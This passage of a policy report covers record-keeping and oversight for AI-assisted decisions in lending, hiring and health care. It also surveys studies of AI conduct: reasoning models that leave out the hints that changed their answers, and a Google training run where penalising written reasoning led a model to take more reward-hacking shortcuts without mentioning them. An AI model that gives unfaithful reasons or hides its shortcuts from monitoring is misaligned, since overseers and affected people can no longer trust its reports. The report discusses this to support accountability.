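The deployer must keep records "reasonably necessary to demonstrate compliance" for three years after each decision. The statute's examples are version identifiers, logs of changes to the system, and documents about changes made to reduce risks. These would show which software was running, but not its output for a particular applicant. The maker must keep similar records for three years and give deployers instructions for human review and a description of the system's limits.

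Other parts of the law will lead companies to store much more. After an adverse outcome, the deployer has 30 days to describe the decision and the AI's role in it. The affected person can then ask to have wrong data corrected and to have a human reconsider the decision, as far as that is commercially reasonable.

The Colorado Department of Law's draft *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (August 2026) would make these duties more demanding. A company would have to state the principal reasons accurately and specifically, and disclose any score that was among them. It could cite a credit score or length of employment as a reason, but not "internal standards". A company that couldn't explain how the AI influenced the decision would be in breach. People could also request every input about them and the final score, rank or recommendation,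 so the company would have to keep all of these.

When a person asks for human review, the August draft would require the company to keep:

- the reviewer's identity, authority and training
- the times of the review
- the evidence available to the reviewer, including anything the person sent
- the reviewer's access to the tool's intended use, limitations, inputs and main factors
- whether the reviewer approved, changed or overrode the output
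- a written justification.

This list is better than any other recording requirement in the state laws described here. The recorded times would show if a reviewer spent only six seconds on a file, and the reviewer has to provide the justification. However, the list applies only to the review, not to the original decision. If a landlord's employee rejects a tenant after glancing at a risk score, and the tenant never asks for a review, nobody has to record those six items.

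Colorado's final rules may differ from the interim draft that the Attorney General's office issued on 6 October. The office held a hearing on 26 October and must adopt the final rules before 1 January 2027, according to its *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*.

#### The argument over agreement with the AI

The October draft presumes that an output influenced a decision about a person if the output was about that person, the decision-maker reviewed it, and it matched the outcome. This would matter a great deal for record-keeping, because the company can rebut the presumption with evidence from the time of the decision, for instance that the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial information.

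In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that the presumption confuses correlation with causation. Crenshaw is right that a trained reviewer who independently reaches the same conclusion as the software would trigger the presumption, and this would happen often. If the software and the reviewer are each right 90% of the time on yes-or-no decisions, and their errors are unrelated, they will agree 82% of the time without either influencing the other.

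Only the company can find out what its reviewer did. Without a presumption of influence, a rejected applicant would have to prove influence using records that the company chose to keep. The presumption gives the company a reason to record the reviewer's work as it happens. But companies will probably design those records to escape the law, because applicants have no right to an explanation or a second review when a decision falls outside it.

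Crenshaw also opposes giving people their scores, arguing that they could use them to work out how a proprietary model operates. A fraud-detection firm has some reason to worry about this. Crenshaw would have companies disclose only the categories of data behind a score. But for a rejected tenant, "rental history" is much less useful than one of the August draft's examples, a score of 82 out of 100 for the risk of property damage. Consumer groups, including the privacy organisation EPIC, have urged Colorado to strengthen its rules.

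#### Exemptions and enforcement

The sepsis alert is exempt from most of the Colorado law on two grounds. The law excludes medical devices that FDA oversees, and it excludes organisations covered by HIPAA, such as hospitals and health plans, except when they make employment decisions. A Colorado hospital would therefore have to keep records when software helps it reject a job application, but not when software alerts a nurse to possible sepsis. The hospital must still give patients a general notice that it uses advanced technologies, and somewhat fuller information if AI helps decide whether they qualify for financial assistance.

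Insurers already subject to Colorado's 2021 law on discriminatory algorithms count as compliant in their insurance business. That law mainly covers how insurers govern and test their models, so it is a poor substitute for a record of each decision.

Only the attorney general can enforce the new law's record-keeping duties. If a violation can be fixed, the attorney general must give the company 60 days to fix it before taking action, unless the company acted knowingly or repeatedly. This 60-day requirement expires in 2030. Carelessly deleting a score may be riskier than sending an incomplete notice, because a company can add the missing sentence within 60 days but can't recreate the score.

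Enforcement is likely to be light at first. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work needs two-fifths of one full-time employee. According to Crenshaw, the Department of Law has said it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. An ordinary company's failure to keep a record will probably go unnoticed unless the rejected person complains.

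### How credit law turns a duty to explain into a duty to record

Lenders have had a similar duty for decades under the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its Regulation B. A lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the principal reasons or explain how to get them. The reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Lenders must keep consumers' applications, the information used to evaluate them and the statement of reasons for 25 months. Applicants have up to five years to sue, so a lender may lawfully discard these records almost three years before that deadline.

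The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau warned in 2023 that lenders using complex models couldn't simply tick the nearest reason on a sample form. It withdrew the warning in May 2025. As *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) points out, the requirement to give accurate reasons is in Regulation B itself, and the 2026 amendments left that requirement unchanged.

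In one reported case, a US credit product used AI agents to check applicants' identities. One agent verified documents, another fetched data from credit bureaus, and others worked out which checks the lender's policy required. A coordinating agent then recommended passing the applicant, referring the case to a person, or rejecting it. At first the software logged the agents' tool calls, but staff could not reliably link those calls to a particular applicant's case, so they could not use the logs to explain a refusal.

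The developers changed every tool so that each call carried the applicant's case number. An auditor who starts from that number should be able to recover:

- the tools the agents used and what came back
- the version of the lender's policy that they applied
- evidence that the software removed personal data before sending anything to the model
- the factors behind the outcome.

An audit trail needs to include the messages between agents as well as each model's input and output. Suppose one agent retrieves an outdated rule about proof of address, a second uses it to mark an applicant as unverified, and a third rejects the application. The third agent's log would contain "unverified" as the reason, and only the messages between the agents would show that the outdated rule caused the rejection. A similar problem in the live system led to unnecessary checks rather than refusals. The agents kept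 applying an old policy while its replacement awaited approval, and an internal audit found the problem before the system's own monitoring did.

The design also checks the chain of events before the software saves an outcome. If the chain has a gap, or lacks an approved policy or a recorded decision, the case goes to a human reviewer. Guda and colleagues prove that the check passes only if five conditions on the log hold, assuming that no tool or model call bypasses the check and nobody can alter the log. They acknowledge that a complete chain can still contain a wrong decision.

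In the published algorithm, the decision engine supplies both the decision and the factors, but Regulation B requires disclosure of the factors *actually* considered. If a language model states a reason other than the real one, the refusal letter will repeat that error.

The system could resolve about four in five cases on the day they arrived, but roughly one applicant in nine never entered it because they lacked the two working contact channels it required. A log of its decisions would omit those people. The bank's operational records are confidential, so outsiders can't check these figures or how well the reconstruction worked. The account still shows how much work a small change can take, since the developers had to modify and retest every tool just to add a case number.

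### Federal attempts to override state laws

As of December 2026, no federal statute overrides state AI laws as a group. The US Senate voted 99–1 in July 2025 to remove a proposed moratorium on them from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also criticised Colorado's original act by name. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so the task force has to persuade judges that a state law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution.

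Elon Musk's company xAI also challenged Colorado's original act in court. Davis Wright Tremaine warned in May that the case might delay the replacement too, but on 20 November Zweifel-Keegan still gave 1 January 2027 as the start date for both states' rules.

According to Guda and colleagues, the 2026 amendments to Regulation B removed the federal test for lending practices that appear neutral but disadvantage a protected group. Lenders must still comply with state laws that keep such a test, and may need results for many applicants to defend themselves under those laws.

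Congress could still override state laws, and the effect would depend on the wording. A ban on state rules written specifically for AI would threaten Colorado's law more than it would threaten ordinary duties to keep personnel files. A company that stops keeping data now in the hope of an override cannot recover that data if Congress doesn't pass one.

The table compares the main laws, with federal credit law in the last row.

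| Law and decision | What it requires someone to record | Who keeps it, and for how long | Who may see it | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120, health coverage | Policies on AI use and reasons for each denial, but not the AI's output | Insurer; no period specific to AI | Regulators can inspect the tool; patients and doctors receive the reasons | State health-plan and insurance regulators |
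| Texas SB 1188, clinical care | No record of the required review | Hospital or practice keeps the chart for the usual period | Patients can request the chart | Attorney general and licensing agencies |
| California civil-rights regulations, hiring | The system's inputs and results, applications and selection criteria | Employer; 4 years | Civil Rights Department; applicants through a lawsuit | Civil Rights Department and private lawsuits |
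| Illinois HB 3773, hiring | No record of the AI's output; the duty is to give notice | No period in the AI provisions | Applicants and employees receive the notice | Department of Human Rights and private lawsuits |
| California privacy regulations, consumer decisions | Risk assessments and consumers' requests | Business; at least 5 years for assessments, 24 months for requests | Regulators; consumers can request an explanation | Privacy agency and attorney general |
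| Colorado SB 26-189, consumer decisions | Whatever is needed to prove compliance; the August draft rules add six items for each human review | Deployer, 3 years after the decision; maker, 3 years after creating the record | Attorney general; the August draft rules let people request their inputs and scores | Attorney general only |
| Federal Regulation B, consumer credit | The application, the information used and the reasons for refusal | Lender; 25 months | Regulators; applicants can get the reasons | Federal regulators and private lawsuits |

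## Whether the recorded reasons and the recorded human review are real

Regulation B and Colorado's draft rules require companies to give the actual reasons for a decision, and several state laws require a person to review it. A company could appear to comply by recording a reason that had nothing to do with the outcome, or the signature of a reviewer who never opened the file. Hash chains and retention periods don't prevent this, because they preserve a record whether or not it is true.

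### How researchers test a model's stated reasons

An explanation is faithful if it matches what produced the output. Researchers can't check this just by reading a language model's reasoning, so they often ask the model a multiple-choice question twice, the second time adding a hint that points to a wrong option, for instance that a Stanford professor favours C. If the answer changes to C, the hint very probably caused the change, so a faithful explanation would mention the professor.

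In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran this test on two reasoning models, which write out steps before answering. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* reports that when the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Explanations that left out the hint also tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so detail is not a sign that an explanation is faithful.

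*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 models that anyone can download. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs, and the models acknowledged the hint in 70% of them. The rate ranged from 40% to 90% across models, but it depended much more on the kind of hint than on the model's size. Models acknowledged using a leaked answer key 79% of the time, following a professor's opinion 54%, and sticking to an answer they had supposedly given earlier 36%. Hospital prompts contain many hints like the last two, such as a referral letter with a colleague's provisional diagnosis or the model's own note from the day before.

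These percentages depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75% in Young's test and 39% in Anthropic's, probably because Young's hints were more explicit and the judging was looser, though the model may also have changed. A second way of judging the same 10,276 runs raised the overall figure from 70% to 83%. So a hospital learns very little from a maker's claim that its model's explanations are "90% faithful" unless the maker also describes the test.

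In Young's study, a keyword search found some mention of the hint in about 88% of the models' reasoning but in only 29% of their final answers. OpenAI's open model, GPT-OSS-120B, mentioned the hint in 93% of its reasoning and in none of its final answers. A hospital that stores only the answer the physician saw would lose most of these mentions. Some model makers don't give customers the full reasoning, so the hospital may not be able to store it.

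*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that an explanation can leave out the hint and still be faithful. A written explanation compresses a large calculation, so it must omit things, and a model may have been swayed by the professor and also reasoned its way to C through the steps it wrote down. A model can also mention a hint it didn't use. The objection is a fair criticism of treating every omission as a lie. But if a patient's diagnosis came from a mistaken guess by the doctor's colleague, the patient needs to know about the guess, even if the rest of the explanation is accurate.

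The hint test can also work on one disputed recommendation if the hospital stored the full prompt. Suppose a language model diagnosed a urinary infection and cited the patient's fever and urine test, but the prompt also contained a triage note reading "probably UTI". An expert could run the same model version 20 times with the note and 20 times without it. If the model names a urinary infection 19 times with the note and 6 times without, the note influenced the diagnosis, even though the model's explanation didn't mention it. A single rerun wouldn't be enough, because the answer can change by chance.

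### What happened when Google penalised the reasoning

During training, Google avoids penalising reasoning that reveals a model's bad behaviour, though a developer might want to do so. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) explains why, using a case in which Google did this by accident. A penalty for shortcuts, meaning tricks that earn a high score without doing the task properly, had also applied to the model's written reasoning.

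Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run in which words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% at the end. The run was not part of any production model, so these figures don't describe Gemini 4 Argon itself.

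If the number of shortcuts rose in proportion to those signs, 100 shortcuts at the start would have become 126 by the end, and the number the model didn't mention in its reasoning would have risen from 11 to 46. Anyone monitoring only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the omissions.

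A hospital can't see how a maker trained its model, but it can ask in the purchase contract whether the maker ever rewarded or penalised the model's written reasoning. If it did, the stored reasoning is weaker evidence. It may still be worth keeping, because most of the shortcuts in Google's run left some trace in the text.

### Why two correct methods can give different reasons

The model behind a sepsis score produces no written reasoning, so software usually explains the score by feature attribution, which assigns each input a share of the score. The screen might list "low blood pressure" and "high lactate" as the main contributors (blood lactate rises in severe sepsis).

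*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of these methods, contains a simple example of how they can disagree without any error. Applied to sepsis, let x₁ be 1 if blood pressure is low and 0 otherwise, let x₂ be 1 if lactate is high and 0 otherwise, and let the model be

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ × x₂

The model gives a warning only if both signs are present. This patient has both, so the output is 1.

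Attribution compares the patient with a reference case, called the baseline. If the baseline is a healthy patient (0, 0), neither sign does anything without the other. A common method, integrated gradients, moves both inputs from 0 to 1 together and adds up how strongly the output responds to each. Each gets

∫₀¹ α dα = ½

If the baseline is instead a patient who already has low blood pressure (1, 0), only the lactate changes, so lactate gets all the credit. In both cases the shares add up to the full change in the output, so the usual arithmetic check doesn't show which explanation to prefer. The first explains why this patient scored higher than a healthy one, and the second explains why this patient scored higher than others with low blood pressure.

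Real models have dozens of inputs, many of them correlated. Some explanation methods calculate what the model would output for low blood pressure and normal lactate, even if hardly any real patient has that combination. In a comparison by Krishna and colleagues that the survey cites, the median correlation between different methods' rankings of the inputs was below 0.5, where 1 means an identical order.

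The record needs to include the attribution method and baseline alongside the reasons, or a later expert can't reproduce them. The choice of method also gives companies some discretion over which reasons they report. A lender could try several legitimate methods, report the one whose top reason is least embarrassing, and still be able to defend every reason it gave.

### What physicians chart and what observers saw

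People's recorded reasons have problems too. *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians' Observed Behavior* (Berdahl, Moran and colleagues, 2019) compared what nine emergency physicians charted with what they did during 180 patient visits at two US teaching hospitals. The physicians were licensed but still training as specialists, and they believed the study was about how they spent their time. Trained observers followed them, recorded the conversations and ticked off each step of the examination.

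Physicians chart which body systems, such as the heart or the abdomen, they asked about and examined. The recordings confirmed only 38.5% of the systems charted as asked about, and observers confirmed 53.2% of those charted as examined. The first figure is low partly because physicians used the stock phrase "all other systems negative", which the researchers counted as a claim to have asked about all 14 systems. Without that phrase, the recordings confirmed 54.2%.

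The charts were fairly reliable about the patient's main problem but unreliable about much of the rest, where most of the unconfirmed entries fell. For patients with abdominal or urinary complaints, observers failed to confirm 3 of 55 charted examinations of that area, but 27 of 33 charted examinations of the ears, nose and throat.

US payment rules encouraged this padding at the time, because physicians could earn more by charting more systems. Since 2023, payment for an emergency visit has not depended on that count, so the problem may have shrunk. But the study may have understated the padding, because three of the original 12 physicians withdrew when they learned its real purpose, and those who stayed may have been more careful.

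A physician's recorded reason for dismissing an AI alert may or may not be the real one. If the software requires a reason before the alert will close, people in a hurry will pick the quickest option, and the log will show thousands of identical reasons. A specific reason is easier to believe because it can be checked. "Already on antibiotics, cultures sent" can be checked against the medication record and the laboratory's log, whereas "low clinical suspicion" is a judgment that no other record can confirm.

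AI-drafted text also raises Castro's worry that physicians will sign reasoning that no person went through. One randomised trial, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, found little sign of this. Software did little better than chance at distinguishing the notes of specialists who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who didn't, and the two groups' notes did not differ significantly in the recorded history, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment.

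That is evidence against wholesale copying, at least when a chatbot helps prepare for a consultation and the physician writes the note. Copying is much easier when software drafts the note. A comparison of groups also can't show whether a particular note reflects the physician's own judgment. Even a stored draft may not show this, because a physician who left it unchanged may have read it and agreed.

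### Whether clinicians catch wrong advice

In several experiments, researchers deliberately gave clinicians wrong AI advice to see whether they would notice. *Augmentation or erosion* describes the clearest one, by Dratsch and colleagues. In it, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they thought was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

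| Radiologist's experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists were swayed least but still got more than half of these cases wrong. *Augmentation or erosion* cautions against applying the figures directly to practice, because the study used no real AI tool and the error rate was part of the design.

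Training doesn't remove the problem either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial in Pakistan, 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI each diagnosed six written cases. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, but for half the physicians, three of the six contained deliberate errors. Average scores were 84.9% with sound advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

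That average probably understates the harm from a wrong recommendation. If the three sound recommendations helped both groups equally, the three flawed ones must have lowered scores by about 28 points. Some physicians may also have avoided the errors by not consulting ChatGPT. NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors, reports that about 70% of participants consulted it.

Clinicians can also follow the AI without changing their own assessment. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* showed radiology residents breast images with wrong AI estimates of cancer risk. In 19.4% of the cases that residents had categorised correctly, they changed the patient's management to follow the AI. A record of the category alone would suggest that they had resisted the advice. The log needs both the assessment and the action, because the AI may influence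 only one of them.

Other studies are more encouraging. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a radiologist gave the second opinion on scans after an AI or another person had given the first. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from the AI. Overall accuracy was still lower with the AI, at 80.8% against 85.0%, because the AI raised more false alarms.

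In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, at least five radiologists disagreed with the AI on each of 86 findings, and the radiologists were right about 76 of them. The children had brittle bones, and experts may know that the AI is less reliable for such patients. Together, the experiments suggest that review works when the reviewer has reason to doubt the AI and can form a separate opinion. AHRQ, the US agency for research on health care quality, warns that hospitals can't assume people will review AI output effectively and consistently.

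### Why a high override rate can be good or bad

The usual complaint about pop-up alerts is the opposite, that physicians ignore them too often. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug-safety alerts. Doctors may be overriding bad alerts, so a board that sees a figure like 90% could be wrong to conclude that its doctors are reckless.

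In *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients*, Nanji and colleagues (2018) reported that clinicians at a large US teaching hospital had overridden 73% of alerts about allergies, drug interactions and duplicate drugs. The researchers then judged samples of overrides across the hospital's alert types and considered about 60% appropriate. The share was 98% for duplicate-drug warnings but only 2% for suggestions to change a drug because of poor kidney function.

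The same click in the same log meant good judgement for one alert and a probable mistake for another. These alerts came from fixed rules, which are easier to judge afterwards than a sepsis score, but the lesson applies equally to AI. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue more generally in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that researchers should stop judging clinical AI mainly by whether clinicians trust, accept or rely on it, since these measures often fail to capture when it is useful.

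### The Cigna and UnitedHealth cases

Two health insurance disputes depend on whether the recorded human decision was real. No court has yet decided that question in either dispute.

Cigna used a system called PXDX to compare the diagnosis on each claim with a list of the tests and procedures it covered for that diagnosis. Cigna sent claims that didn't match to its doctors to refuse. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong reported in ProPublica in March 2023 that, according to internal documents, the doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims through this system over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor told them it took ten seconds to sign off on 50 claims at a time.

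Patients sued in California that July. Cigna says that PXDX is simple sorting software, not AI, that it speeds up payment to doctors, and that it is used after patients have received care. In March 2025 a federal judge dismissed some of the claims and let others proceed. That ruling means only that the remaining claims would be legally valid if the alleged facts were true, and there appears to have been no trial since.

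The UnitedHealth case concerns nH Predict, an algorithm that estimates how long an older patient will need care after leaving hospital. Payerchin reported in November 2023, in *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients' health insurance coverage, lawsuit says*, that the proposed class action could involve thousands of people in 21 states. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used the algorithm's estimates to override treating doctors and disciplined employees who departed from those estimates. UnitedHealth says the tool only helps plan a patient's care and that medical directors decide on coverage under Medicare's criteria.

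The best-known allegation is that more than 90% of the refusals were reversed when patients appealed. Potter (2026) reports in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* that social media posts have turned this into a claim that the AI has a 90% error rate. But the complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. For every 100,000 refusals, that would mean 200 appeals and at least 180 reversals. Those reversals would prove that 180 patients wrongly lost coverage at first, but the other 99,800 refusals would remain untested. People probably appeal when they have a strong case, so the true error rate could be far below 90%. It could also be high if frail patients gave up on good claims.

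In February 2025 the court dismissed most of the claims but let those for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith go forward. In March 2026 a judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about nH Predict (Zachary, 2026, *Your Denial Doesn't Have to Be Correct*). Potter wrote in a late September update that the company was turning over internal information, but there had been no finding on whether the allegations were true.

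Per-decision records could help settle both cases. For Cigna, they could help show whether the doctor opened the file at all. For UnitedHealth, the plaintiffs could compare the predicted length of each stay with the day coverage ended. If coverage kept ending on the predicted day for patients who recovered at very different speeds, it would be hard to believe that someone had judged each case individually. Records of any discipline for disagreeing with the prediction would matter just as much, because a reviewer who can lose their job for disagreeing doesn't have the authority that their signature implies.

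### Elish's "moral crumple zone" and Green's critique of oversight rules

In both disputes, an organisation may have used a person's name to cover a machine's decision. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for what can happen to that person. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued in 2019 that the nearest human in a complex automated system can similarly absorb the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected. Public accounts concentrated on the pilots' mistakes, though automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

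The crumple zone is close to the "liability sponge" that Giorgetti and colleagues describe in clinics. Per-decision records can make the problem worse by singling out individuals, but sometimes the human deserves the blame. A physician who had 60 alerts and three other emergencies that night may have been a crumple zone, but one who had a single alert, ten free minutes and the power to order tests was not. A log that covers the whole shift can help distinguish the two cases.

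In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly can't do the oversight the policies require. Green argues that the policies therefore do harm, because officials can adopt a faulty algorithm and point to the human reviewer as a safeguard. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, under Green's proposal.

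Oversight does sometimes work, as with the radiologists who overturned the AI's fracture readings, but this is only a limited objection to Green's argument because such studies are the evidence Green wants to see. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) raises a better objection by pointing out that a person can be involved for reasons other than catching errors, such as treating the affected person with dignity, slowing the process down or providing someone to hold responsible. A patient who has lost coverage may want to explain their situation to a human being even if that person is no more accurate than the software.

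That reply supports having a person involved, but it doesn't justify a review that takes 1.2 seconds per case, which is too little time to give anyone a hearing. Green's requirement also seems practical for hospitals. Before relying on physicians to catch a model's errors, a hospital could measure how many they catch, and its logs already contain some of the data.

### What the numbers in a log can prove

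Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them are wrong, and reviewers reject 10. Even if every rejection was correct, at least 90 errors got through. In general, if E recommendations are wrong and reviewers reject R, at least E − R errors get through, and we can calculate this without knowing what the reviewers were thinking.

This works in only one direction.

| Reviewers reject | Fewest errors that passed | Most errors that passed |
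|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 100 |
| 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 300 | 0 | 100 |

A high rejection rate can't prove that human review succeeded, because reviewers may have rejected the wrong cases, although a very low rate can prove that it failed. Suppose 200 of 1,000 sepsis alerts are real and physicians dismiss 800. They may have dismissed all 800 false alerts, or all 200 real ones and 600 false ones. The override rate is 80% either way, and telling which happened requires records linked to patient outcomes.

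The log also doesn't contain E. Someone has to estimate it, usually by having experts re-examine a random sample without seeing the reviewer's decision. If they check 200 of the 1,000 recommendations and find 20 wrong, the best estimate is 100 errors, but the true number could plausibly be as low as 66. It would then be safe to claim only that at least 56 errors passed. An organisation that never takes such a sample may have no evidence that its reviewers missed anything, even if they missed many errors.

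#### Viewing time

Very short review times are good evidence that nobody read the file, since no one can assess a 200-page medical history in 1.2 seconds. But the log measures how long a screen was open, and a reviewer may have studied the patient elsewhere, as the physician in the invented case may have done. Averages can also mislead when people sign off in batches. If a reviewer approves 50 claims together in ten seconds, the average is 0.2 seconds per claim, even though the reviewer didn't spend 0.2 seconds on each one.

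A long review time is weak evidence of a real review, because a reviewer can open a file and leave the desk. If management sets a minimum of 30 seconds, or the software keeps the "agree" button inactive for that long, the log will fill up with reviews that last just over 30 seconds. Activity within the file, such as opening the scan or scrolling to the test results, is more informative and harder to fake, though a determined person can click through pages without reading them.

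#### Agreement rates

A perfect reviewer would agree 99% of the time with an AI that is right 99% of the time, so a high agreement rate alone doesn't show that the reviewer is a rubber stamp. It is more useful to compare the rate with the agreement expected if the AI's and the reviewer's errors were unrelated. In the Colorado example, where the software and the reviewer were each right 90% of the time, that was 82%. Much more agreement suggests that the reviewer is following the AI, or that both get the same hard cases wrong.

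Agreement among several reviewers is no better as evidence if they all saw the same AI output. In the fracture study, a standard measure of agreement between radiologists, calculated per examination, rose from 0.52 to 0.74 when they used the AI. The AI may have raised agreement partly by helping them find real fractures and partly by leading them to make the same mistakes.

Targets also make this measure unreliable. Staff who have to disagree with 5% of recommendations will find 5% to change, probably by correcting dates or rejecting recommendations in low-stakes cases. Pressure to agree, which the plaintiffs allege at UnitedHealth, lowers the disagreement rate. A more informative method is to record the reviewer's opinion before showing the AI's answer, then count how often the reviewer switches to a wrong answer and how often to a right one. This takes longer, so it may be practical only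 for a sample of cases.

#### Planted test cases

The most direct way for an organisation to check human review is to insert a recommendation it knows to be wrong and see whether anybody catches it, much as the hint test does with models. Airport security has long tested screeners this way, using software that projects images of fake weapons into X-rays of real bags and notifies the screener afterwards.

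A small number of planted errors proves less than people tend to expect. A reviewer who catches all 20 could still be missing up to 14% of such errors, at the usual 95% level of confidence. The planted errors also have to resemble the AI's real ones. An insurer could easily inflate its results by planting absurd recommendations, such as a hip replacement for a patient with a cold, and then report the reviewers' 100% score to the regulator. The test is much fairer if an outsider chooses the errors from the AI's real past mistakes.

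Reviewers may recognise the test cases or warn each other, in which case the log will show them spending much longer on the planted files than on the rest. Frequent tests can also make reviewers more alert. That is good for patients, but it means the measured catch rate won't last if the testing stops.

In medicine, the more serious problem is that a planted error could hurt a patient. A hospital can't tell a physician that a septic patient is well to test whether the physician notices. It could use old cases in a separate session, but the physicians would then know they were being tested and would have more time than on a night shift. Insurers and employers can use invented files more safely, as long as the system blocks any resulting letter and marks the entry as a test, so that no later reader mistakes it for a decision about a real person.

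## What boards and insurers can learn from the records

The invented hospital's directors will probably never read the log entry for 03:20, and checking individual reviewers is a job for managers. Directors need totals drawn from thousands of entries. In some companies, stockholders can sue directors who don't try to oversee the company's most serious risks, which gives directors a personal reason to ask for those totals.

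### Directors' duty of oversight in Delaware

Many large US companies are incorporated in Delaware, including HCA Healthcare, the biggest for-profit hospital chain. The duty takes its name from *Caremark*, a 1996 ruling by the state's Court of Chancery about a health care company. According to JD Supra, directors can breach it by completely failing to set up a reporting system, or by setting one up and then consciously failing to monitor it.

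In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court applied this duty to Blue Bell, an ice cream company whose products had caused a fatal listeria outbreak. The board had no committee for food safety and no regular process for hearing about it. Blue Bell argued that it had complied with FDA rules, but the court did not accept this as proof that the board was monitoring safety. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) explains that directors must make a good-faith effort to monitor "mission critical" issues. By the same reasoning, a hospital company's board couldn't rely on FDA clearance of a sepsis model as its only oversight.

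Two rulings about Boeing by Judge Morgan Zurn show what courts look for. The first, *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2021), allowed the stockholders' claim against the directors to proceed after two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. No board committee was specifically responsible for airplane safety, and no committee's charter mentioned it. The stockholders had obtained more than 44,100 documents before suing, and Zurn considered it reasonable to infer that if those documents contained no evidence helpful to the directors, none existed. Gaps in the board's records therefore counted against the directors, whereas gaps in an alert log tend to count against the patient. The case settled for $237.5 million, which the directors' insurers paid.

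In August 2026 Zurn dismissed a second suit, over a door plug that blew out of an Alaska Airlines plane in January 2024. By then the board was receiving detailed safety reports, and the plaintiffs argued that these were warnings it had ignored. Zurn agreed with Boeing that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is", according to *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability* by Nelles, Traps and colleagues, whose law firm represented Boeing. Zurn called the reports "yellow flags" at most, and noted that reports of problems under active investigation may show that oversight is working.

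The second accident was far less deadly, but the rulings depended on what the directors had tried to find out and how they had responded. If a Delaware company owned the invented hospital, one patient's septic shock would not show that its directors had breached their duty. They would face a greater risk of liability if they had received a report that doctors were dismissing alerts for patients who later died, and the minutes recorded no questions or follow-up. Even then, the plaintiffs would have to prove bad faith, which is much harder than proving carelessness. *2024 Caremark Developments*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, finds that the few claims that survive early dismissal generally involve egregious facts, usually including loss of life or health.

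The law also gives boards a reason to document their work. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks* (2021) advises directors to record their oversight in a form the company can give to stockholders. But directors could protect themselves with a long monthly report that does little for patients.

Most US hospitals are outside this law. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports a 2025 national survey in which 67% of hospitals were non-profit, 20% were government-owned and 13% were for-profit. A non-profit has no stockholders to sue its directors, so enforcement usually falls to the state attorney general. Its directors still owe duties of care and loyalty under state law. Medicare's conditions for hospitals also make the governing body legally responsible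 for how the hospital is run, whoever owns it.

### Turning single records into figures for the board

The table covers three months of sepsis alerts at the invented hospital and counts only the first alert for each patient.

| | Emergency department | Medical wards | Surgical wards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with an alert | 800 | 600 | 300 |
| Of these, patients with sepsis | 200 | 100 | 50 |
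| Alerts per case found | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Alerts with no recorded response | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Override rate, where the response is known | 60% | 85% | 85% |
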